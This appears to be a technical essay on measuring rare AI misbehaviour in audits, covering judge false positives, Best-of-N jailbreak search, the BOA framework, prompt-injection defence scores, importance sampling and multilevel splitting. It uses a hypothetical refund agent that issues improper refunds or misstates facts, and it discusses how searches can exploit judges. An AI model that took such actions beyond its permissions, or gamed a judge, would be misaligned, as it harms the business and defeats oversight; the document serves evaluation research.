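Suppose all the false flags come from warm refusals, in which the refund agent apologises at length but still says no. Warm refusals make up 1% of conversations, and the judge flags one in ten of them, so the overall false-flag rate is still about 1 in 1,000. A saved opening that always leads to a warm refusal has an estimated value of 0.10, compared with about 0.009 for a saved promise that leads to a real refund in 1% of continuations. The search therefore sends nearly all its continuations to the warm refusals, and the share of correct flags falls from 8% towards zero.

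An evaluator can limit the damage by using the judge only to choose branches and using a more reliable check to decide what counts as a case. If a person reads ten flags from the warm refusals and finds all ten false, the program can set that branch's value to zero and search elsewhere. Wei and colleagues likewise find that tree search works best when the final result can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming.

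*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence from red-teaming. Its researchers ran several attack methods on four open models and used one judge to select the replies that looked harmful. People then labelled more than 6,000 of these. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were not, so only about 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round and calls the set relatively balanced, so the figure needs some caution.)

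The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The sample left out every reply that the first judge had considered safe, including all the obvious refusals it had recognised, so these figures don't mean that judges guess at random on all transcripts. But a search guided by a judge produces much the same kind of sample, made up of transcripts that a judge has already scored highly.

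Best-of-N draws up to 10,000 replies per request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. That correction can understate the success rate when a request has several flagged replies. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, a request with ten flags has about a 92% chance of containing at least one real case. Errors for the same request are probably not independent, so the true chance is lower. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

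The evidence that search actively exploits the judge is weaker. If the attacks had become better at fooling the judges, the judges' scores should have risen while human ratings of harm stayed flat. Human ratings did stay roughly flat as the attacks progressed, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently.

### Resampling until a judge accepts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the simplest search of this kind. A model writes programs until one passes a set of unit tests, and a larger hidden set of tests then checks whether the accepted program is correct. On any one task, the chance that the accepted program is correct equals the share of passing programs that are correct. More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but they don't raise that share. As a result, several weaker models could not match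 a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

False positives also became more common as the number of attempts grew. The model solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later attempts went to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. These models are now old, and the increase in false positives varied a lot between them, but the argument about the share of correct programs doesn't depend on the model.

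An audit that repeats each scenario until the judge flags something has the same problem. Suppose one scenario in ten produces the behaviour in 5% of its conversations and the rest never produce it. As before, the judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean conversations. A scenario's first flag is correct about 76% of the time if it comes within the first 20 conversations, but less than once in 500 if it comes between the 101st and the 1,000th. The evaluator should record how many attempts came before each flag and check the late ones most carefully.

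Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random. In the notation above, the chance that the submitted sample is correct is

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = t · p and s = a + f · (1 − p)

The first factor is the share of the judge's flags that are correct. The second is the chance that the judge flags anything, which approaches 1 as N grows. Their product therefore can't exceed the first factor, which is 8% for the 1-in-10,000 behaviour.

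Submitting the highest-scoring sample has a different ceiling, which is the share of correct cases among the very highest scores. If the judge gives every real refund 0.9 and an occasional warm refusal 1.0, a large enough search will almost always submit a warm refusal.

Running the judge several times on each transcript helps only if its mistakes are random. Suppose the evaluator takes the majority verdict of three calls, and each call independently catches a real case 90% of the time. If each call also has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly flagging a clean transcript, the share of flags that are correct rises from 8% to 97%. If the judge wrongly flags the same clean transcripts every time, the share rises only to 9%.

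Real judges often make the second kind of mistake. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judge models. Voting lowered the attainable share of correct answers on those problems, but not on a set of science questions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some types of request but were consistently wrong. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a person or a program.

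### The peak score in the Value Probes study

Jao and Lampinen measure each audit by its peak score, the highest score the judge gives any exchange. A beam search in their experiments produces 96 exchanges, and one overrated exchange can set the result. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of giving each exchange an undeserved high score, 62% of beam-search audits with no real misbehaviour would contain at least one such score. For a single conversation of 12 exchanges, the figure would be 11%. The real effect is probably smaller, because exchanges in the same branch share most of their text and the judge's errors on them are related. Averaging ten repeated audits doesn't remove the bias, because each audit takes its own maximum.

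The beam search with random selection also produces 96 exchanges, so the probes' gain over it can't come from having more chances at a high score. The Petri comparison is weaker because it matches the number of tokens, not the number of scored exchanges. If Petri's exchanges were longer, its audits had fewer chances at a high score, which could explain part of the gap.

Comparing the search with random selection does not control for errors the probes learn from the judge. The probes are trained on a judge's scores, and the final measure is also a judge's score. If the judge scores warm refusals too high, the probe learns to give high values to conversations that lead to them, the search finds more of them, and the peak score rises without any more misbehaviour.

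One result counts partly against this explanation. On Gemma 4 31B, probes trained on the smaller model's audits still beat random selection by 0.11 when Claude Opus 4.8 did the final scoring instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet supplied the training scores, as it did the final scores in the main comparison, the gain does not depend on mistakes that only Sonnet makes. But both judges come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes. Jao and Lampinen report no human check of the highest-scoring exchanges.

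The judge's instructions also affect what a peak means, because the judge must score how strongly the target's replies "exhibit or move toward" the behaviour. A refund agent that promises to look for an exception has moved towards an improper refund, so it can score well above zero even if it never issues one. The difference between 0.72 and 0.80 could reflect more misbehaviour, or more conversations that came close to it.

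The remedy for lucky branches also works here. After the judge picks the peak exchange, a person or a different judge can score it again, and the report can use the second score. This takes one extra judgement per audit. Asking the same judge again would help little, because it runs at temperature zero where possible and would usually give the same score.

### Leakage checks

A score can also reflect the wrong part of the input. The prompts in an audit contain the name of the behaviour, a label for the scenario and the auditor's instructions. A judge may give a conversation a high score because the prompts mention blackmail, even if the target refuses to take part. A probe trained on those scores can then learn to detect the scenario instead of the target's behaviour.

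Jao and Lampinen list five checks that an experiment should pass before anyone trusts its scores, but they give no results for them.

| Check | What the evaluator does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes behaviour names, scenario labels and auditor instructions, then has the judge score the transcripts again | The scores change a lot |
| Metadata only | Gives the judge the scenario without any of the target's replies | The scores are above the minimum |
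| Held-out scenarios | Trains the probe on some scenarios and tests it on others | The probe works only on scenarios it has seen |
| Prefix only | Trains a probe on the scenario text, before the target has replied | The probe predicts the judge's scores better than chance |
| Permuted labels | Shuffles the behaviour labels between scenarios and trains the probe again | The probe still scores well |

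The prefix-only check is too strict for a value estimate. Some scenarios are more likely than others to lead to the behaviour, so a good estimate should differ between them before the first reply. For example, a shop whose instructions mention discontinued gift cards has a higher risk of improper refunds. The check is more useful for a score that is meant to measure what the target has already done.

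The probes' gain over random selection suggests that they learned more than scenario labels. But it doesn't rule out leakage in the judge, which could raise every method's scores.

A judge that overrates warm refusals could pass all five checks, because its scores depend on the target's replies and not on the metadata. The checks test only whether a score comes from the right part of the transcript, so testing whether it is correct requires a comparison with verified cases.

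### Probes that learn how the data was made

Jao and Lampinen's early comparison tested four ways to pair conversations. The probe that had learned a second model's style had an AUC of 0.94 on its own kind of test data, but performed at about chance on the other kinds.

A second probe, trained on contrasting replies that the target wrote under different system instructions, failed in a similar way. It also reached 0.94 on its own test data but averaged 0.43 on the other three kinds, which is worse than guessing. Jao and Lampinen attribute this to reply length. If the replies that show the behaviour are longer in one data set and shorter in another, a probe that learns to rely on length from the first will rank the second backwards. When they tested the two probes on each other's data, the AUCs were 0.35 and 0.32.

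The two methods with lower scores on their own data transferred better. A probe trained on small edits to existing replies had an AUC of only 0.66 on similar pairs, but it averaged 0.60 on the other kinds and reached 0.90 on the pairs written by a separate model. An evaluator who chose the probe with the best score on its own data would therefore have chosen one of the two that transferred worst.

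All four test sets excluded examples that had leaked from training, but that wasn't enough to reveal the problem. The evaluator also needs test data made in a different way. For the refund agent, the evaluator could train the probe on audits by one auditor model and test it on conversations from another, with replies of similar length in both groups. The search will produce different data anyway, because it reaches conversations that were rare or absent in training and selects for those where the probe's output is unusually high.

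These experiments used yes/no probes, so they don't show that the later Value Probes have the same fault. Training on recorded audits avoids some of the artificial differences because no one has to write a contrasting reply.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Researchers have tested sampled values more thoroughly in mathematical reasoning than in audits. A process reward model scores each step of a solution for correctness. To avoid paying people to label millions of steps, researchers often sample several continuations from each step and check their final answers. The step then gets either a soft label, which is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, or a hard label, which records whether any of them does.

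Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found serious problems with such labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled eight continuations per step. Under hard labelling, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. But a model may make an error and still reach the right answer, or take a correct step and fail later. If a correct step leads to the right answer in 20% of continuations, all eight will fail 17% of the time, and the step will be labelled wrong. If a wrong step leads to the right answer in 10% of continuations, at least one of the eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the step will be labelled correct.

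The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. They tested how well each version picked the best of eight solutions and how well it found the first wrong step in a solution.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Accuracy when picking from eight solutions | Score for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
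| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests, with sampled labels looking best when only the final answer counts and worst when the step itself counts. The differences in the first test were small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%.

The weakness was clearest for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model trained on an existing set of sampled labels found the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, while the same model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where sampled labels and a judge model agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. Training on this subset worked much better than training on all the sampled labels.

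Later work also treats sampled step labels as unreliable. *SCAN* (2025) tries to remove errors from the labels, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) changes the training to tolerate them.

Sampling more continuations would reduce the noise in these estimates, but it would not fix the rest of the error. A sampled value estimates how likely a result is from a given point, and the right result can still be likely after a wrong step. Suppose the refund agent misreads a delivery date and tries to refund a 45-day-old order, but the order system rejects the request. The conversation ends without a refund, so its value for improper refunds is zero. An auditor looking for misread dates would need a judge that checks the agent's statements, because the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake.

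The results are also evidence against multiplying the values of successive steps. For models trained on sampled labels, Zhang and colleagues got better results from the last step's score than from the product of all the scores. Each value already accounts for everything that might happen later. In the earlier refund conversation, the values after the promise, the false statement and the refund were 0.01, 0.90 and 1. Their product, 0.009, is not the probability of any event. An evaluator can multiply the chances of reaching each step from the one before, but those chances are different quantities from the values.

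### Deciding what an estimate is good for

Ranking branches requires less accuracy than reporting a rate. Iyengar proves this for a planner that chooses between ways of spending a sampling budget, and the same argument applies to branches. The loss from picking the wrong option is at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors in the estimates. A judge that overrates every branch equally therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that overrates only warm refusals can change it.

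Tests of how well value estimates rank branches should compare branches from the same prefix. On a set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that a judge model's scores had an AUC of 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within a task. The first figure was higher because tasks with higher average scores were also easier to solve.

An evaluator can decide how to use an estimate in four steps.

1. Choose a way to verify cases that doesn't rely on the score guiding the search. A program is best where one exists. Otherwise, a person should read the transcripts without seeing the judge's scores.

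2. To test the ranking, take pairs of branches from the same prefix, sample the same number of new continuations from both and count the verified cases. Leave out ties. If the branch with the higher estimate produces more cases in at least 15 of 20 pairs, the estimates are fit for ranking, since guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time.

3. To report a rate, choose the branch first, then sample a fixed number of new continuations with the same auditor and settings. Verify every outcome, or measure the judge's errors on that branch and correct for them. The result is the rate after that prefix, and the report should give it with an interval.

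4. If the estimates fail the ranking test, or verified cases are too rare to run it, don't use them to steer the search. Spread the continuations evenly or find an intermediate event that a person or a program can verify. Without the new sample from step 3, don't report a rate either. Any transcript that passes verification still counts as a witness.

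## From a found transcript to a probability

Suppose an auditor's search finds a transcript in which the refund agent refunds a 45-day-old order. The transcript shows that the behaviour is possible, but it may be no evidence about this particular agent. The argument for this has three steps.

1. When the software samples from the full vocabulary, every possible text has a probability above zero.
2. A search with enough freedom can reach any text with a probability above zero.
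3. The same search would therefore produce a similar transcript from any language model, careful or careless.

The first step fails for many deployed systems because they don't sample from the full vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each point, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The settings that Lin and colleagues use for the Qwen2.5 models keep at most 20 tokens at each point, so some texts have a probability of exactly zero. But this can still leave a search about 10^260 possible replies of 200 tokens to choose from.

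The second step depends on how the search works. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 would write a given 200-token reply once in about 10^940 attempts, so blind search will never find it. A search that can branch after every token needs about 100 draws per token, or 20,000 in total, if each target token has a probability of 1%. The agent's chance of writing the same reply in one go is 1 in 10^400, so the search in effect determined what the reply said by selecting from the tokens the agent supplied.

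Letting the auditor send any message can have the same effect. The auditor can, for example, ask the agent to repeat a sentence approving a refund. If the judge reads only the text, almost any model will fail this test.

The argument works against a transcript presented on its own, but an evaluator can answer it by reporting how the search found the transcript. For example, the evaluator can report how likely the agent was to produce those words. The reply assembled token by token is about 10^314 times less likely than an ordinary 200-token reply whose tokens have an average probability of 37%.

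An evaluator who records the number of draws at each point can also estimate how unusual the transcript is by multiplying those numbers. If a search needed 100 openings and then 100 continuations, the probability is roughly 1 in 10,000, even though the search made only 200 draws. Searches that resample whole replies usually select much less strongly than the token-by-token search. If the auditor keeps the best of five replies at each of five turns, a new reply beats the saved one about one time in six, so an ordinary conversation would beat the saved replies at all five turns about once in 7,800 attempts.

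Another answer is to limit the inputs. If the auditor may use only messages that real customers have sent, an improper refund is a failure the shop could face. The evaluator can also choose a behaviour that is hard to produce by luck. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, consider testing a model on a very wide range of inputs for any catastrophic act. They note that "catastrophe" would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

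### Why the share of successes is not a rate

A witness's likelihood and the amount of search needed to find it make it informative, but they don't give the frequency of the behaviour. Neither does the share of successful runs in the search tree. Suppose the auditor draws 100 openings, finds one promise to look for an exception, and runs 400 continuations from it, four of which end in a refund. That is 4 refunds in 500 runs, or 0.8%, which is 80 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

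The share also depends on how many continuations the auditor samples. With 4,000 continuations from the same promise, it would be about 1%. As that number grows, the share approaches the rate after a promise, because the 100 openings make up a smaller fraction of the total.

To recover the overall rate, the evaluator has to weight the refund rate after the promise (4/400) by the chance of reaching the promise (1/100), which gives 1 in 10,000. In a search guided by UCT, the choice of where to continue depends on all the earlier scores, so the correct weights are much harder to work out. If the search used customer messages that are rare in practice, the evaluator also needs their frequencies.

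### BOA and the likelihood budget

Lin and colleagues build the likelihood of a transcript into the search. Their framework, BOA, searches over the target model's outputs and leaves the task prompt fixed. The evaluator specifies the model, its sampling settings, the prompt, the tools, the judge and a likelihood budget ε. BOA then looks for transcripts that the judge rates as unsafe and that the agent has a reasonable chance of producing.

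A fixed minimum probability would not work, because longer texts are less likely. At 50% per token, a particular 10-token reply has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and a 100-token reply about 1 in 10^30. BOA therefore compares each course with others of the same length:

L(n) = the average probability of the first n tokens, over courses of at least n tokens that the agent generates

τ(n) = ε · L(n)

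A course r is within the budget if its probability is at least τ(n), where n is its length. Only the agent's own tokens count towards the probability. The safety score is the share of the in-budget probability that belongs to safe courses:

S = Σ Pr(r) over safe in-budget courses / Σ Pr(r) over all in-budget courses

Suppose the refund agent has three courses of action within budget. It refuses with probability 0.06, refers the customer to a manager with probability 0.03, and issues an improper refund with probability 0.01. The score is (0.06 + 0.03) / (0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.9.

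BOA searches in chunks of four tokens, with at most ten alternatives at each point, because calling the judge after every token would use up the time before the agent had finished a single tool call. Within a turn, BOA first explores many different openings, then concentrates on the branches that look least safe. Once a turn is complete, the environment runs any tool call and returns the result, and BOA searches the next turn. It proceeds breadth-first across turns, covering all the saved branches at one turn before moving on to the next.

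The judge scores a finished transcript directly. For an unfinished branch, BOA samples continuations and averages their scores. In the experiments, it used five continuations of 100 tokens each. A branch point's score is the average of the scores of the branches below it, weighted by each branch's probability. If a tool call can't run, BOA marks it as safe without using the judge.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, with a limit of 600 seconds per prompt. They chose prompts on which greedy decoding was safe for all four models, for some or for none. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest average score, 0.53, followed by Llama-3.1-70B with 0.52. On prompts where the models' greedy results differed, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.18. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.88 on the prompts where every greedy result was safe, so BOA found unsafe courses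 of action that a single greedy run had missed.

They also used the score to test a defence against prompt injection, in which text inside a tool result is meant to redirect the agent. The defence is an instruction not to act on such text. The last two columns cover seven injection cases, and the cost columns cover the 72 prompts.

| Model | Tokens per prompt | Seconds per prompt | Score without defence | Score with defence |
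|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92,900 | 358 | 0.396 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6,700 | 122 | 0.423 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12,800 | 139 | 0.803 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,100 | 190 | 0.812 | 0.939 |

A more general safety reminder helped three of the models but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 0.327. With only seven cases, that drop could easily be noise.

### What the safety score leaves out

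Lin and colleagues describe the score as the probability that the agent behaves safely, but it covers only the courses within the budget, which may be a small part of what the agent does. The average L(n) depends heavily on the most repeated texts. Suppose the refund agent gives one stock refusal word for word in 10% of conversations, and the other 90% are spread evenly over a million wordings of the same length. Each of those wordings has a probability of 9 in 10 million, but L(n) is about 0.01, almost entirely because of the stock refusal.

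With ε at 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and only the stock refusal is within the budget. The safety score is then 1, even if one in a hundred of the other replies approves an improper refund, which would make the true rate of improper refunds 0.9%. Lowering ε to 1 in 12,000 would include the other replies, but the evaluator would have to know that this was needed.

The experiments are further from a probability than the definition is, because Lin and colleagues report the share of explored courses that the judge labelled safe and don't say that they weighted it by probability. Since BOA deliberately spends more time on branches that look unsafe, this share has the same problem as the 4 refunds in 500 runs. It may still be useful for comparing models, but the amount of exploration varied widely between them. The search generated 84 times as many tokens for Llama-3.1-8B as for Llama-3.1-70B,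 which Lin and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's many invalid tool calls.

If the token count includes continuations, the 70-billion-parameter model's 1,100 tokens would cover them for only about two branches. Its searches also averaged far less than the 600-second limit, so at least two-thirds of them must have stopped early, though the paper doesn't explain why.

The paper also gives no value of ε for these runs, and the printed algorithm applies ε differently from the definition. Between turns, it compares ε with each branch's share of the sampled branches' total probability, not with τ(n). Ten equally likely branches would each have a 10% share, however improbable they all were. The number of prompts is also unclear, since six prompts in each of eight risk categories would make 48, not 72.

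The experiments also don't show that BOA finds more than ordinary sampling, because the only baseline was one greedy run per prompt. Lin and colleagues estimate that, for most models, the search uses as much compute as 10 to 20 ordinary samples. If 12% of an agent's runs are unsafe, 20 ordinary samples would include at least one unsafe run 92% of the time. A comparison using equal compute would have shown whether the search adds anything.

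In principle, BOA can also certify that no in-budget course is unsafe, but only if it has examined all of them. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so there can be no more than 1/τ(n) in-budget courses of length n. If L(n) is 0.9^n and ε is 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 8,200 courses of 20 tokens or 1.4 trillion courses of 200 tokens. A certificate may therefore be feasible for a short, predictable tool call but not for a long conversation. The experimental search could not have provided one, because about 90% of the time, ten draws at a branch point would miss an alternative that has a 1% probability.

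Even a complete search would depend on the environment always giving the same response to the same tool call. Suppose the shop's order system times out once in 1,000 lookups, and the agent then guesses the delivery date. If BOA gets the normal response, it never explores the time-out. If it gets the time-out, it treats that response as certain and makes the agent look much less safe than it is.

### Importance sampling

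Importance sampling gives a rate for the whole behaviour, not only for an in-budget part. The evaluator samples from a modified model that shows the behaviour more often, then gives each example a weight that corrects for the change:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ), summed over the runs that show the behaviour

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model produces the text y, q(y) is the same probability for the modified model, and N is the total number of runs.

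Suppose the evaluator modifies the refund agent so that it makes a promise in half of its conversations instead of 1 in 100, and issues a refund after half of its promises instead of 1 in 100. A quarter of the runs then end in a refund. Each of these runs has a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.0004, and the other runs count as zero, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004, or 1 in 10,000.

In a conversation, the weight depends only on the target model's token probabilities. The auditor's messages and the tool results have the same probabilities under p and q, so those probabilities cancel out. This holds even if the order system responds at random, as long as the auditor and the tools behave the same way with both models. However, the evaluator needs the original model's token probabilities for text that model didn't write, and many closed models don't provide them.

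Importance sampling also needs q to be above zero wherever the original model can produce the behaviour. A more common failure is that q is above zero but far too small. Suppose the true refund rate is 2 in 10,000, and half of the refunds follow a promise while the other half happen because the agent misreads a date. The modified agent makes many promises, but it issues a refund after misreading a date only once in a million conversations.

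A sample of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no misread dates, in which case the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of samples, a single misread date has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, which is 50 times too high. The method is therefore right on average even though almost every individual estimate is wrong. The usual diagnostic, which measures how much the weights vary, doesn't reveal the problem. In a sample with no misread dates, all the weights look reasonable because the cases with large weights are missing.

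Long texts make this worse because the weight is the product of p/q over all the tokens. If p is 5% higher than q at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the weights. For a tree search, q would have to be the probability that the whole search, including its choices of where to branch, produces a given transcript. The tilted sampling in WILT is a better candidate, since the software has both probabilities for every token. But WILT's floor excludes unlikely tokens, so it would miss refunds that need one. The evaluator would also have to use all the sampled conversations, not only the ones with the highest scores.

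### From single tokens to whole replies

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, introduced low-probability estimation for language models. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers and drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They wanted to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to obtain reference values, then tested the methods on tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, allowing each method 65,536 model calls.

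The importance samplers changed the inputs to favour the chosen token and corrected for the change. Activation extrapolation methods did not require finding an example. The best of them split each recorded activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by this recombination method, and both beat plain sampling.

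Searching for examples can still be the wrong way to estimate a probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code made by scrambling the input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete replies from the five models they had sampled 10,000 times per request. They built the modified model by adding a fixed vector to the target's activations, taken from the difference between the target's average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They then brought the modified model closer to the target, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the target after the first few tokens. After the switch, p and q are the same, so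 the weight depends only on those first tokens.

The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough for rates of about 1 in 10,000. The plain-sampling estimates came from only 10,000 replies per request, so they can't confirm the accuracy of much smaller estimates. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one.

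Yang and colleagues estimate much smaller probabilities with a method called Iterative Unalignment. They train a copy of the model to produce the behaviour more often and penalise the copy for moving too far from the original, increasing the penalty if the importance weights become too uneven. After training, they sample from the copy and weight the samples as usual. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need examples of the behaviour to start with, only a signal that tends to rise with it.

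They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In most of the events, a particular word or part of a word appeared somewhere in a short text, so they could calculate accurate reference rates down to 1 in a billion. The table shows how many samples they needed for 95% of the estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. All the rows are for ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small, and the first row is an average over ten events.

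| Event | True rate | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| Three words in a fixed order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in a fixed order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

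In the last row, the method took about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling because of the training, so it is worthwhile only for very rare events. The any-order event was harder than the fixed-order one because the copy had to learn every order in which the words could appear. An improper refund can happen in many more ways than three words can be ordered, and a good training signal for it would be harder to find. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since an estimate of 1 in a million could mean anywhere from 10 to 1,000 improper refunds in 100 million conversations.

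### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no modified model and no token probabilities. It divides one rare event into several more common ones and branches from the runs that reach each stage. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels of a progress score s, and the behaviour occurs when s reaches the last level, then

Pr(s reaches Lₖ) = Pr(s reaches L₁) × Pr(s reaches L₂, given L₁) × … × Pr(s reaches Lₖ, given Lₖ₋₁)

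Suppose the judge rates the refund conversation's progress from 0 to 1, and the levels are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 1 means that an improper refund has gone through. The evaluator starts 1,000 conversations and, whenever one first reaches 0.25, saves the prefix up to that point. If 100 reach 0.25, the pass rate is 0.1. The evaluator then makes 1,000 random draws from these 100 prefixes, with repeats allowed, and continues each copy until it reaches 0.5 or ends. The evaluator repeats these steps for 0.75 and 1. If the pass rate is 0.1 at all four levels, the estimated probability of an improper refund is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

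This takes 4,000 partial conversations. If all the prefixes saved at a level are equally promising, the standard error is about 19% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need roughly 278,000 complete conversations to reach the same precision. Multiplying success rates at the milestones of a multi-step task uses the same formula.

Splitting resembles beam search, except that it continues from prefixes drawn at random from all those that reached the level, rather than from the highest-scoring ones. If the evaluator continued only the ten most accommodating conversations, the later pass rates would be too high, and the product of the pass rates would overestimate the behaviour's rate. As with any value estimate, the auditor also has to follow the same strategy throughout.

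The method depends on a score that rises before the behaviour occurs. Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, an agent misreads a date and goes straight from an ordinary answer to a refund. The first batch of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a case, so most estimates will leave out this route, however carefully the evaluator measures the gradual one.

Prefixes with the same score can also have very different chances of leading to a refund. If only one in 100 of the prefixes that reach 0.25 can lead to one, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such prefix. In that case, running more copies of the sampled prefixes doesn't help, and the estimate may fall to zero at a later level. The pass counts from a single run don't show how much the results vary, but repeating the whole procedure with new conversations does.

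A model at temperature zero adds another difficulty, because every copy of a prefix continues identically. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by applying splitting to activations instead of text. They use Wu and Hilton's models and reference rates. Their progress score is the gap between the raw score of the chosen token and that of its strongest competitor, and the event occurs when the gap reaches zero. At each level, the program copies the activations that reached it and moves the copies slightly at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy back below the level.

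In its ideal form, splitting gives estimates that are right on average. This version does so only to the extent that a simple statistical distribution describes the model's real activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. Their method was less biased overall than Wu and Hilton's recombination method, which tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events, but its errors varied more from token to token. The importance samplers often found no example for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero.

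The better method depended on how the comparison penalised errors. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer one. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the recombination method did better because it mostly overestimated. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer overestimates, but a team with little time to investigate false alarms might not.

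### Extrapolating from more common cases

An evaluator can also measure the behaviour where it is common and extend the trend to where it is rare. Pernice and Aranguri do this with two versions of the same model, the original and one modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They mix the two versions' logits, the raw scores that are converted into token probabilities. A parameter α sets the mix, from 0 for the modified version alone to 1 for the original alone. They found that once the mixed model complies with a harmful request less than 50% of the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises.

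For example, if the mixed model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, extending the line gives 0.1% for the original model. If the true curve drops a hundredfold over the last step instead of tenfold, that estimate is ten times too high. The measured points would not reveal the error, and Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

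Their claim of 30 times fewer samples is about ranking requests, not estimating rates accurately. They took HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100, then tested whether the method could separate those with at least one compliant reply in 100,000 from those with none. It matched the AUC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. AUC depends only on the ranking, so estimates that were all ten times too high would give the same result. The two groups also depend on a judge model's labels, and one refusal wrongly labelled compliant among 100,000 is enough to put a request in the wrong group.

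The method also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model unmodified. Angell and colleagues tune their modified model to keep the importance weights stable, so the result doesn't show that extrapolation beats importance sampling at its best. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the same procedure to a whole automated audit, including one with several turns. This would give the probability that the audit finds a failure, which is different from the failure rate among ordinary users.

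Jones and colleagues extrapolate across inputs instead of models. They measure the elicitation probability p of each input in a random sample, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, −log p for the riskiest input shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 customer messages leads to a refund once in 10,000 replies, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, so it has been multiplied by 0.75. The forecast applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in messages. For 10,000 messages, −log p is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, which means a refund in about 0.6% of replies to the riskiest message. For 100,000 messages, the forecast is about 2%.

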